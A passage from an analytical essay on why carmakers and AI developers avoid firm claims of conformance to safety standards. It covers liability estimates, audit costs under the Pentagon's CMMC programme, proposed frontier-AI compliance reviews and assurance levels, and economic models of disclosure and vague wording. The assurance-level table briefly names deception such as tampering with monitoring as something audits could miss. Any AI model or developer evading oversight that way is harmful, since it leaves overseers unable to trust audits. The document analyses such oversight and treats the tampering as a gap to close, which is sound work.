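If the B2 conforms to ISO 26262, Norvane has a 30% chance of losing the suit and a 2% chance of paying punitive damages. If it doesn't conform, the chances are 50% and 10%. If Norvane has also knowingly published a false claim of conformance, the chance of punitive damages rises to 25%, because the jury will hear that the company misled people.

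A company can also face a legal case over the published claim itself. We assume that a true claim has a 2% chance of leading to an accusation that costs $5 million to fight and settle, and that a knowingly false one has a 30% chance of leading to a $10 million loss. The table gives Norvane's expected legal cost.

| | No published claim | Published claim |
|---|---|---|
| The B2 conforms | $0.76 million | $0.86 million |
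| The B2 does not conform | $1.80 million | $6.00 million |

For example, the top left figure is 20% of the sum of $3 million (a 30% chance of losing $10 million) and $0.8 million (a 2% chance of losing $40 million).

Conforming saves Norvane about $1 million even if it never publishes a claim. Publishing one raises its costs by only $100,000 if the claim is true, which a few extra sales might cover, but by $4.2 million if it is false. On these numbers, a company that is sure it conforms has only a weak legal reason not to say so.

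But if Norvane's managers think there is only a 90% chance that the B2 conforms, publishing the claim adds $510,000 to the company's expected costs, about five times as much as when they are certain. That figure overstates the cost of an honest mistake, which juries and fraud law treat more leniently than a lie. Still, doubt about its own conformance could deter a company much more than the fear that someone will attack a true claim. Norvane could reduce the risk by listing its deviations and claiming only what it has checked.

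### Is it enough to conform quietly?

The table is based on the assumption that a published claim gives a company no extra protection in court. Marchant's cases support this, since the company's conduct is what counts. Norvane could go years without publishing a claim and still, after a crash, show the jury its test records and call its assessor as a witness.

The rules of evidence also make the published claim more useful to Norvane's opponents than to Norvane. A plaintiff may read a company's own statement to the jury. The company generally can't use the same statement to prove that it conformed, because that would be hearsay. It needs records or witnesses to prove conformance whether or not it published the claim.

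But a small effect on juries could reverse the result. A dated public claim might persuade jurors that Norvane took the standard seriously before anyone got hurt, and a court is more likely to admit it for that purpose. Suppose it reduced the chance of losing from 30% to 29% and the chance of punitive damages from 2% to 1%. Norvane would save $100,000, exactly what the claim cost. It is plausible that publishing adds risk and little protection, but this is unproven without evidence of how juries react to such claims.

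Published claims might also help other companies. Courts give more weight to a standard that the industry has widely accepted, and acceptance is easier to show if several companies have said publicly that they conform. Each new claim would therefore strengthen the legal defense of every manufacturer that conforms, while only the company that made the claim would bear the risk.

Each new claim of conformance would increase the legal risk for manufacturers that don't conform. Marchant imagines a plaintiff's lawyer telling the jury that other manufacturers conformed and this one cut corners. The lawyer can't easily make that argument about self-driving cars while no manufacturer publicly commits to the standards. The lack of public commitments therefore gives some protection to the manufacturers that fall furthest short of the standards, whether or not anyone intended it.

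### Can plaintiffs obtain an audit?

A plaintiff can usually obtain a company's audit reports. In federal court, each side may demand relevant material that isn't privileged, as long as the effort is proportionate to the dispute. An ordinary engineering audit or certification report isn't privileged just because the company considers it confidential, although a judge may order the plaintiff not to publish it.

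Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an audit, hoping to protect it from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications that seek or give legal advice, and a separate rule covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who knows that a test never took place must say so if asked under oath. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. The court concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar report without any lawsuit.

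An audit done for marketing or certification would be even harder to protect from disclosure. A company that wants to show a jury the favourable parts of an audit will usually have to disclose the rest.

This risk comes mainly from the audit itself. If an auditor finds a gap and the company doesn't fix it, a plaintiff can argue that the company knew of the danger, and conformance may not prevent punitive damages if it did. Keeping the audit private doesn't help much, because a competent lawyer will ask for every safety assessment.

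Once a company announces the result of an audit, a lawyer can compare the announcement with the audit report. If Edge Case's report on Aurora's safety case lists some unmet requirements, "substantively aligned with industry best practices" may still be true, while "conforms to UL 4600" might not be. This is a legal reason to prefer loose wording even after a favourable audit, but Aurora and Edge Case may have chosen their wording for other reasons.

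### Marchant's partial shield

Marchant wants courts to admit private safety standards as evidence in lawsuits over self-driving vehicles and give them real weight, and wants state legislatures to confirm this by statute, especially for punitive damages. Conformance would count in a manufacturer's favour without guaranteeing that it wins, and failure to conform would count against it. Marchant expects manufacturers to commit to the standards for the prospect of legal protection, and thinks the standards would give judges and jurors a benchmark for technology they don't understand.

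Marchant sees several difficulties with the plan. Courts would have to decide how widely the industry must have adopted a standard, and what to do when standards compete. Self-driving vehicles have five main standards, which cover different parts of the problem, so it is unclear how much protection a company should get for meeting three of them. Industry members dominate many of the committees that write the standards, although Marchant thinks that outside members and consensus rules limit the bias. The standards are also under copyright and can cost a couple of hundred dollars each, but this is a minor problem in a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

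A jury would probably struggle to determine whether the company conformed. Marchant notes that some private standards come with third-party certification, but that none of the standards for self-driving vehicles did when he wrote. Without certification, each side would hire experts to argue over thousands of pages of engineering records.

Marchant starts from the problem that no manufacturer publicly commits to conformance, but the plan also rewards manufacturers that conform without saying so. A manufacturer could make no public claim, prove after a crash that it had conformed, and still receive the protection. Most states already offer some version of this protection, and it has not led to public claims. To encourage them, a legislature would have to protect only companies that had declared conformance before the accident.

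### Do lawyers tell companies to stay quiet?

There is little public evidence on this. Koopman's suggestion about cautious company lawyers is an engineer's inference from how companies behave. Marchant writes that manufacturers are very concerned about liability, but that concern could lead a lawyer to recommend conformance as easily as silence. Widen and Koopman describe the industry's posture towards law and regulation as adversarial, which is consistent with cautious legal advice but doesn't show what the advice was.

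Companies' wording often looks as if a lawyer has reviewed it, as in Motional's disclaimer and OpenAI's separate document for regulators. After the settlement, Illumina's spokesperson said the company had invested in its programmes "to align with cybersecurity best practices". A cautious lawyer would approve of "align with", but a press officer unaware of the False Claims Act might also choose the phrase.

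There is better evidence that manufacturers and their lawyers value conformance once a lawsuit has begun. Werner asked Pennsylvania's highest court to let it tell a jury that its scaffold met the standards. The US Chamber of Commerce supported Werner, arguing that compliance should be a defence because this would encourage manufacturers to comply. DLA Piper calls evidence about standards "often-helpful" to defendants. These examples suggest that conformance is useful in court, but they don't show that lawyers advise against announcing it beforehand.

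Direct evidence will be hard to get because legal advice is privileged. Researchers could confidentially survey company lawyers about whether they had ever replaced "conforms to" with weaker wording, and why. They could also check whether other makers of sequencing machines softened their published cybersecurity claims after Illumina settled in July 2025.

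## What does it cost to have a claim checked, and can it cost less?

Official and scholarly estimates of the cost of checking a safety or security claim range from about $100,000, for a defence contractor's computer security, to several million dollars a year, for the closest scrutiny researchers have proposed for an AI developer. The largest carmakers and AI developers can easily afford these amounts. They have more reason to worry about delay, about showing secrets to outsiders, and about repeating the work whenever the product changes. A company can reduce most of these burdens by claiming less, but the claim is useful only if the company says exactly what it left out.

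### What a defence contractor pays

The most detailed official figures come from the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements from NIST, the same ones LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score on.

For years the Department of Defense took contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. It set a deadline of December 2017 but let contractors write plans for closing any gaps. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the regulation that established the programme, acknowledges that some contractors wrote plans with no end date and put off full compliance for years. The Department's inspector general had also found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. CMMC therefore added outside certification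 for many contractors, while others could still assess themselves.

The Department estimated what each kind of assessment would cost one contractor.

| | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $34,277 | $43,403 |
| Outside certification | $101,752 | $112,345 |
| Part of certification that pays the assessors | $31,234 | $52,056 |
| Part that pays for the contractor's own staff and consultants | $70,518 | $60,289 |

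Even with outside certification, the contractor's own work costs more than the assessors do. The Department assumed that a larger contractor's staff would spend about 610 hours preparing for and going through the assessment, while the assessors would spend 200. A small contractor also pays more for its own side of the work than for the assessors, because it has to hire computer specialists at $260 an hour. Contractors of either size must repeat the assessment every three years and affirm each year that they still comply.

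The figures are averages, not market prices, and they exclude the cost of meeting the standard because contractors should already meet it. That cost can be far larger. At CMMC's highest level, which adds new requirements, the Department estimated that a larger contractor would initially spend $21.1 million on engineering and $39,021 on the assessment, although the government assessors don't charge for their work. A company that calls certification too expensive may therefore be referring to the cost of meeting the standard.

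### Costs that are not on the invoice

An assessor can't give credit for work that left no record. If Norvane's engineers tested the B2's brakes but saved no results, they would have to run the tests again or persuade the assessor some other way. Gatik's engineers had a milder problem, since they had results but had to translate them for TÜV SÜD.

Checking also takes time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect even a limited audit of an AI system to take a few weeks, and a more thorough one to take months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, quote a figure of roughly 110 days between major AI model releases, so a four-month audit might end after the model's successor was on sale. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a week, holding it back for six weeks would postpone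 $60 million of revenue, a hundred times the price of a $600,000 audit. A developer could avoid the wait by commissioning the audit after release, but then the audit couldn't stop a dangerous model from being released.

Outside auditors may also leak what they see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about twelve a year across all those companies and every kind of third party, so audits probably caused very few. But an AI developer could lose far more from one leak than most companies could, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) has the model. Developers can reduce the risk by making auditors read documents on site and logging every file they open,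 though this slows the audit.

### Could the fees alone deter a large company?

A similar check of a vehicle or an AI model would probably cost more than a CMMC assessment. Under CMMC, every contractor faces the same 110 requirements, and the assessor examines a familiar kind of computer network. An assessor applying UL 4600 has to follow a long argument about a particular vehicle and judge whether the evidence supports it.

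Edge Case's audit of Aurora's safety case took three months. If five people had worked on it full time at the hourly rate the Defense Department assumed, the fee would have been about $680,000. This is a rough estimate, since Edge Case may have used more or fewer people and charged a different rate.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost an AI developer $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

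Even $5 million a year would come to only $5 per vehicle for a carmaker that sells a million vehicles a year, or 0.5% of revenue for an AI developer that takes in $1 billion a year. The largest developers take in many times that. Fees of this size can't by themselves explain why such companies avoid formal claims, and Waymo, Aurora and Gatik have already paid for audits of some kind. But the fees could deter a small supplier, a start-up, or a large company that expects nothing in return.

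### Why a pass or fail verdict is expensive

An auditor who must say whether a company "conforms" or "does not conform" has to answer difficult questions that an auditor who only describes what the company does can leave open. Loosely worded requirements make this slow. Homewood and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain decisions. This is as hard to break as xAI's "may utilize". When a commitment is vague, a reviewer can spend time working out what the company meant, pass almost any behaviour, or report that compliance is impossible to determine. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with ones that require the developer to consult an expert if a particular event occurs.

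The Defense Department created a conditional status so that contractors would not fail an assessment over one small gap. It applies to contractors that score at least 80% and miss only certain permitted requirements. They have 180 days to close the gaps, and then they pay for a second assessment.

When software changes often, any assessment of it soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. If Norvane updates the B2's software from release 4.1 to 4.2, an assessor has to work out which of the old evidence still applies, even if the change turns out to be harmless.

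According to Gomez and colleagues, audits of a model's behaviour cost the most and delay releases the most. They also expire the fastest, because people keep finding new ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, are cheap and stay valid much longer. Gomez and colleagues based this ranking on judgement, not measurement, but it fits what self-driving companies have done. Waymo and Aurora made their firmest claims about programmes and management systems, which are cheaper to check than a driving system and change less often.

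### Too few assessors

CMMC was about to test whether outside certification could work on a large scale. About 80,000 contractors were expected to need it (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). In May 2026 there were only around 100 approved assessors, and experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands to reduce waits and fees. To assess 80,000 contractors every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 267 assessments a year, or more than one every working day.

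In July 2026, the Department suspended the main requirement for outside certification, four months before it was due to take effect. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". Contractors must still meet the NIST standard and assess themselves, and the government will assess some of them.

The Department estimates that the suspension saves a small contractor that already meets the standard about $67,000 over three years, which could matter to a firm with one modest contract. But I suspect many contractors had not met the standard and feared the cost of doing so, which an outside assessor would have forced them to pay. Dave Schroeder, a national security specialist at the University of Wisconsin, also thought the suspension likely happened because too few contractors were ready.

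The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review of the CMMC programme, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most responses came from contractors who would otherwise have had to pay. By October, a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

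Self-assessment still seems to be unreliable. Contractors' scores reached a record high in August 2026 even though contractors doubted their accuracy (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). The Department has now found self-attestation unreliable and outside certification too burdensome.

AI developers would have trouble finding assessors who are both competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would have to audit. They recommend barring lead auditors from holding such shares, but allowing other team members to hold them if they disclose it. There are also so few frontier developers that an audit firm could easily come to depend on one of them for much of its income, and would then have a reason to write favorable reports to keep that client. A shortage of suitable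 assessors can therefore make audits less trustworthy as well as slower and more expensive.

### How a review of a safety framework would run

Homewood and colleagues explain how an outside reviewer could check whether an AI developer follows its own frontier safety framework. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from a review of whether the framework is good enough.

The developer first chooses a reviewer. A large accounting firm such as Deloitte or KPMG knows how to check compliance and keep secrets but knows little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of reviewer. METR employs one of the paper's authors, so it has some stake in the idea.

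Next, someone turns each commitment into specific checks. If a developer has promised to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, the checks might cover whether two employees are responsible for monitoring the safety case, whether staff review possible threats every quarter, and whether they meet after each release. The reviewer carries out a random sample of these checks and notes any failures.

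Homewood and colleagues would let the developer write the checks itself or hire a firm to write them. This is convenient, but it lets the developer interpret requirements in its own favor. Before a review of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have written its own reading of the disputed cybersecurity requirement into the checks, and the reviewer would then have found that OpenAI complied. The reviewer should at least compare the checks with the published framework and report any requirement that the developer has narrowed.

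The reviewer then examines evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational evidence, from interviews and from watching staff at work, shows what happens day to day. Technical evidence includes system logs and tests of the model. Each tier gives the reviewer more confidence than the one before but exposes more of the company's secrets.

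Finally, the developer decides what to publish. It could say nothing, announce that a review took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. It might also commit in advance to delay a release if the reviewer finds a serious failure.

In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads only structural evidence and the developer announces that the review took place. The public would learn almost nothing from this. In a middle version, an accounting firm and an AI testing firm also read internal procedures and interview staff once a year. The developer publishes the overall result and gives a summary privately to customers and government bodies. I think this middle version is the least a developer could do to support a public claim that it follows its framework.

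The main benefit is probably that staff follow the framework more carefully when they expect someone to check. The board can also learn from a review about failures that managers missed or kept quiet. A review also gives competitors evidence that a rival is keeping its promises, which might ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described when the company dropped its promise to pause.

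The reviewer may be wrong, and a false pass could be worse than no review if people rely on it. Employees may also withhold information from the reviewer, because they fear retaliation or because a record that the company knew of a danger could help someone sue it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can support the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much checking was done to reach a conclusion. Several authors work for assessment organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might gain business if developers adopted the scheme.

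| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface, and a little internal information | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Safety cases, records of decisions and incidents, samples of training logs, and staff from several teams | Secret models or training runs; problems outside the sample |
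| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the inner workings of every model | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites inspected at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should be trustworthy enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty.

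Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

A developer that wants to claim conformance to its framework probably needs an AAL-2 audit, which costs around $1 million or more. An AAL-1 audit can find a dangerous capability or an obvious gap in the developer's documents, but it can't show whether staff followed them. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm, for example, that the developer completed its required checks before a particular release.

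The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a developer advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without giving the conclusion, customers would learn how thorough the audit was but not what the auditor found.

### Can a company's own auditors do it for less?

Many large companies have an internal audit team that reports to the board and not to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI developers. The team could examine sensitive material without sending it outside the company, and it could keep checking between releases.

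Internal auditors are well placed to find missing records before an outside reviewer arrives, which would shorten the outside review. But the company pays the auditors' salaries, so outsiders have less reason to believe them. Gomez and colleagues suggest having an employee lead the team and bring in outside specialists. The specialists supply missing expertise and add some independence, but a public claim would still rest largely on the company's word.

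### A smaller claim that someone can check

Suppose Merrow, an invented AI developer, writes on its website: "We work with outside experts to ensure that our models meet our rigorous safety framework." It could replace this with a limited but checkable claim:

> "In May 2026, Pellard, a reviewer we paid, checked whether we followed version 2.1 of our safety framework when we released Merrow 4 on 2 April. Pellard chose six of the framework's twelve commitments on biological weapons at random. It read our records and interviewed nine employees but did not test the model. We met five of the six commitments and missed the other because we released the model four days before an outside expert finished testing its safeguards. This finding expires on 2 October 2026 or when we change those safeguards, whichever comes first. Pellard approved this summary and sent its full report to our regulator."

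Each limit on the claim saves Merrow something and costs the reader something.

| Limit | What Merrow saves | What the reader gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: biological weapons only | Reviewers for every other risk | Any assurance about cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Sampling: six commitments of twelve | About half the checking | Any finding about the other six |
| A published deviation | Having to withhold the claim because of one failure | A simple yes; the reader must judge how serious the failure was |
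| A lower level of assurance: records and interviews only | Giving outsiders access to the model | Evidence that the safeguards work |
| An expiry date | A promise to keep the claim true indefinitely | Assurance about later versions |
| A confidential report with a public summary | Exposure of its secrets | The chance to check Pellard's reasoning |

A narrow scope is the easiest limit to abuse, because Merrow can choose the area where it did best. A regulator or the reviewer could choose the area instead.

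Sampling is much better for finding widespread carelessness than a single mistake. Suppose an assessor picks 50 of Norvane's 400 test records at random. If 20 records are missing, the assessor has about a 94% chance of finding a gap. If only one is missing, the chance is 12.5%. A sample can therefore support a claim that Norvane generally keeps its records, but not a claim that it met every requirement. Merrow's reviewer checked six commitments and found one failure, so a reader should suspect there is another among the six it didn't check.

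An expiry date works only if someone notices when the facts change. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), which put CMMC into contracts, dropped a proposed duty to tell contracting officers about security lapses and changes in compliance. Contractors had called the duty unclear and said it duplicated other reports. They must still report security incidents and affirm their compliance every year, but a contractor that quietly stops meeting a requirement could keep a clean record for months. Merrow's claim has the same weakness, because Merrow decides whether it has changed the safeguards. Merrow could fix this cheaply by having Pellard compare the safeguards with the reviewed version once a month.

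The published deviation gives up the least. It is somewhat embarrassing for Merrow, but the reader learns more from it than from a bare statement that Merrow complied.

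## What does a company gain from vague wording or silence?

Vague wording lets a company take credit for a standard without promising to meet it, and silence leaves the company with no claim to defend. Economic theory predicts that neither should work for long, because buyers should suspect a company that could prove its quality and doesn't. In a laboratory test of that prediction, many people were not suspicious enough. But gullibility can't fully explain the silence, since researchers have also found companies that earned a certificate and didn't publicize it. Some of them seem to have feared looking like hypocrites, and others probably expected customers to misread the label.

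Merrow, the AI developer in the last example, might therefore impress fewer people with the checkable claim than with the vague sentence about "outside experts," even after paying the reviewer's fee. The field studies of such choices looked at sustainability awards and organic wine, so they are better evidence of why companies keep quiet than of how often carmakers or AI developers do.

### One sentence for several readers

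The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is a poor measure of how well an organisation communicates. People in organisations have several goals that often conflict, and a deliberately ambiguous statement may serve more of them than a precise one. Eisenberg called this strategic ambiguity. He said it lets people who disagree unite behind the same words and makes it easier to change course later. He also said it reinforces the audience's existing opinion of the speaker, which helps speakers with a good reputation.

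Norvane could get all three benefits from its sentence "Our engineering process draws on ISO 26262." A van buyer may take it to mean that the B2 brake controller meets the standard. An engineer who knows about the two missed requirements can still consider the sentence true, and a lawyer sees nothing in it that a plaintiff could easily disprove. The declaration that lists the two deviations is more informative, but it might worry both the buyer and the lawyer.

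A company can also keep a vague sentence through almost any change of plan. If Norvane drops a required test next year to save money, it will have to correct or withdraw a declaration of conformance, but it can leave the vague sentence on its website. Self-driving companies that work "in the spirit of" ISO 26262 and AI developers whose frameworks contain exception clauses have the same freedom. Ambiguous statements are also easier to deny, according to *They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn* (2023).

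The third use suggests that vague wording helps a company most when people already trust it. Norvane's "draws on" sentence gives readers no reason to change their minds about the company. Regular customers will assume the phrase means something close to full conformance, while critics will assume the company is hiding a gap.

Vague wording can come from an internal compromise, without any plan to mislead. Perhaps Norvane's engineers wanted to write "conforms to", the lawyer wanted to write nothing, and the sales staff wanted to mention the standard somehow. "Draws on" may have been the only wording they could all accept. An outsider can't tell such a compromise from an attempt to hide a gap.

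### Why silence should fail

Vague wording helps a company only if readers give it some credit. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a well-known economic argument that readers shouldn't. Suppose a company knows its own quality, can prove it for free and can't lie about it, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

Suppose product quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. If every company is silent, buyers expect the average and pay 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would then earn more by proving its quality. Once those companies have done so, buyers know that a silent company is below 0.5, so they pay it only 0.25. Now every company above 0.25 wants to prove its quality too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from doing so. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, buyers would treat a carmaker that never mentioned ISO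 26262 as if it had ignored the standard completely.

In practice, proving quality costs money. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), a study of corporate environmental claims, credits Verrecchia's 1983 work with showing that this cost can stop the unravelling. Suppose proof costs *c*, and a company of quality *t* earns the same whether it speaks or not. If it speaks, it earns *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, buyers pay the average quality of all silent companies, which is *t*/2. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so every company with quality below 2*c* stays silent.

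If proving quality costs 0.1, companies with a quality below 0.2 stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1. If it costs 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and buyers pay silent companies 0.3. A company with a quality of 0.55 is better than most, but it would have only 0.25 left after paying to prove its quality, so it stays silent and gets 0.3.

For every company to stay silent, proving conformance would have to cost at least half the price difference between the best product and the worst. The cost matters only relative to what buyers would pay for the proof. Assessors' fees are far below half the value of a large carmaker's product, but if car buyers would pay almost nothing extra for conformance to ISO 26262, even a cheap audit is expensive by comparison. This may be why a supplier that sells to engineers gets a certificate while the carmaker it supplies makes no claim.

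The calculation so far assumes that every buyer draws the right conclusion from silence. Suppose half of them treat a silent company as average and would pay 0.5. A silent company that sells equally to both kinds of buyer earns half of *t*/2 plus half of 0.5, or *t*/4 + 0.25. With a cost of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.47. Silent companies then receive 0.37 on average for products with an average quality of 0.23.

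A vague claim could raise the threshold further. Suppose any company can write "informed by ISO 26262" for free, and the trusting half of buyers take the phrase to mean a quality of 0.7. The other half ignore it because it proves nothing. Every company that would have stayed silent now uses the phrase, and the threshold rises to 0.6.

| Cost of proof | What buyers infer from a company that proves nothing | Companies that prove nothing | What those companies earn | Their average quality |
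|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All infer correctly | Only the very worst | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | All infer correctly | Below 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | All infer correctly | Below 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | Half assume average quality | Below 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | Half assume average quality | Below 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | Half assume average quality | Below 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | Half take a vague claim to mean 0.7 | Below 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

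In the fourth row, proof is free, yet a third of the companies still don't offer it. A regulator that subsidised audits would therefore get fewer claims than it hoped if many buyers remained trusting. Those buyers bear the loss, paying 0.7 in the last row for products worth 0.3 on average.

The numbers are invented, and the model omits at least one factor that matters for safety standards: a company may not know its own quality. An unsure company would have to spend money to find out what it could prove, and the results might be worse than it hoped.

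### Do people suspect the silent?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. If, for example, the information is a whole number from 1 to 5 and the sender gains when the receiver guesses high, the theory predicts that a sender with a 5 would reveal it, then so would a sender with a 4, and so on down. A receiver who is told nothing should therefore guess 1.

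Senders in the experiment revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed, and the receivers' actions largely matched their stated beliefs. The receivers who guessed too high therefore seem to have misjudged what silence meant. If they had understood it but acted carelessly, their stated beliefs would have been more accurate than their actions.

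Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more information, and the senders' expectations were accurate on average. This result fits the model above, in which a company stays silent because it correctly expects some buyers to give it the benefit of the doubt. The result doesn't show that any particular carmaker reasons this way.

The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. A buyer who often learns what silent sellers were hiding will presumably become more suspicious. An engineer who buys hundreds of components and inspects them gets this feedback. Someone who buys a car every eight years gets almost none. Most cars never have a serious electronic fault, and a driver whose car does have one is unlikely to find out whether the maker followed ISO 26262.

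Real buyers may be even less suspicious than the receivers, who knew that the sender had information and had decided not to share it. A car buyer who has never heard of ISO 26262 doesn't notice that the brochure omits it. But some professionals do look for such omissions. Koopman searched for a carmaker's claim of conformance and told readers that there was none. Anyone who follows that work can draw the inference without knowing the standard, though few car buyers follow that work.

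### Companies that hid an honour

In all of these models, a company with good news wants people to hear it. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, followed over time a group of corporations in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent list of companies with good sustainability records. Some of them, however, chose at times not to mention that they had earned a place on it.

Carlos and Lewis argue that the firms stayed silent because they were afraid of looking hypocritical. If a company boasts about its environmental record while its neighbours accuse it of poisoning a river, journalists can put the boast and the accusation in the same headline. The cost of proof can't explain the silence, because the firms had already done whatever the index required and a sentence on a website costs almost nothing.

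The pattern of silence supports this explanation. Firms were less likely to publicise their membership when they faced a reputational threat that seemed to contradict it directly, such as a challenge to their environmental conduct. The effect was stronger among firms with better environmental reputations, which had more to lose, and when the audience understood and valued the index. An informed audience probably makes a certificate more useful in most cases, but it will also notice the contradiction.

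Companies under attack might cut back on all publicity, which would produce some of the same silence. But that wouldn't easily explain why the silence depended on whether the threat contradicted the membership. The study is observational, though, and the researchers inferred the fear of hypocrisy from what the firms did.

An outsider who took one of these firms' silence to mean that it wasn't in the index would have been wrong. But silence was more common when a firm had an environmental problem, so an outsider who treated it as a mild warning about the firm's conduct would sometimes have been right.

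Norvane might behave in the same way. Suppose the B2 holds a valid ISO 26262 certificate and a van maker recalls 4,000 vans because of a brake fault. The certificate may still be sound, since no standard can guarantee that a brake never fails. But "certified to ISO 26262" would now look bad on Norvane's home page, so the company could take the phrase down and keep sending the certificate to any engineer who asks for it.

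The comparison between sustainability indexes and safety standards is limited. An index rates a whole company on many subjects, so almost any environmental scandal seems to contradict it. A claim that the B2 conforms to ISO 26262 is much narrower, so a scandal about Norvane's seat belts wouldn't contradict it. The fear of seeming hypocritical should therefore be weaker for a well-defined safety claim, unless the public reads the claim as a promise that the product is safe. Outsiders can also easily look up who belongs to an index, so a silent member hides very little, whereas a company can keep its conformance to UL 4600 secret.

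### When critics do the checking

Companies have some reason to think that boasting attracts critics. Lyon and Maxwell compare BP, which often publicised its efforts against climate change, with Exxon, which had been one of the loudest climate sceptics. Activists denounced BP at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg but gave Exxon less attention. Lyon and Maxwell also cite Peloza's 2005 interviews with managers responsible for corporate social responsibility. Many of the managers worried that promoting their work would look self-serving, and one said that the company didn't want to "go out thumping our chests". The interviews are unusually direct evidence of a motive, although they rely on managers' own accounts of their modesty.

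Activists often have good grounds to complain of greenwash, which Lyon and Maxwell define as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while holding back some of the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. Their best example is a US government programme in which electricity companies voluntarily reported cuts in greenhouse gases. Kim and Lyon found that between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell at the companies that didn't take part. The programme's rules let companies report only their successful projects, so the participants broke no law.

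Lyon and Maxwell modelled what happens when activists punish companies for reporting successes while hiding failures. In the model, a company has two projects, each of which may succeed or fail. Its manager may not learn the results in time to report them, and investors can't tell which results the manager knows. The manager can withhold a result but can't lie. If the company reports one success and nothing about the other project, an activist investigates. If the activist finds a hidden failure, the company is penalised, perhaps through a boycott. A company that reports nothing isn't penalised, because it hasn't claimed a success.

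Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result in time. In this case, the manager knows that one project succeeded and the other failed. The table applies the model to a company with a strong reputation, whose projects investors expect to succeed 80% of the time, and to one with a weak reputation, whose projects they expect to succeed 20% of the time. The penalty is the company's expected loss from hiding the failure, allowing for the chance that the activist never finds it.

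| Reputation | Expected penalty | Value if it reports both results | Value if it reports only the success | Value if it reports nothing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | Reports only the success |
| Strong | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.27 | Reports nothing |
| Weak | 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.22 | Reports only the success |
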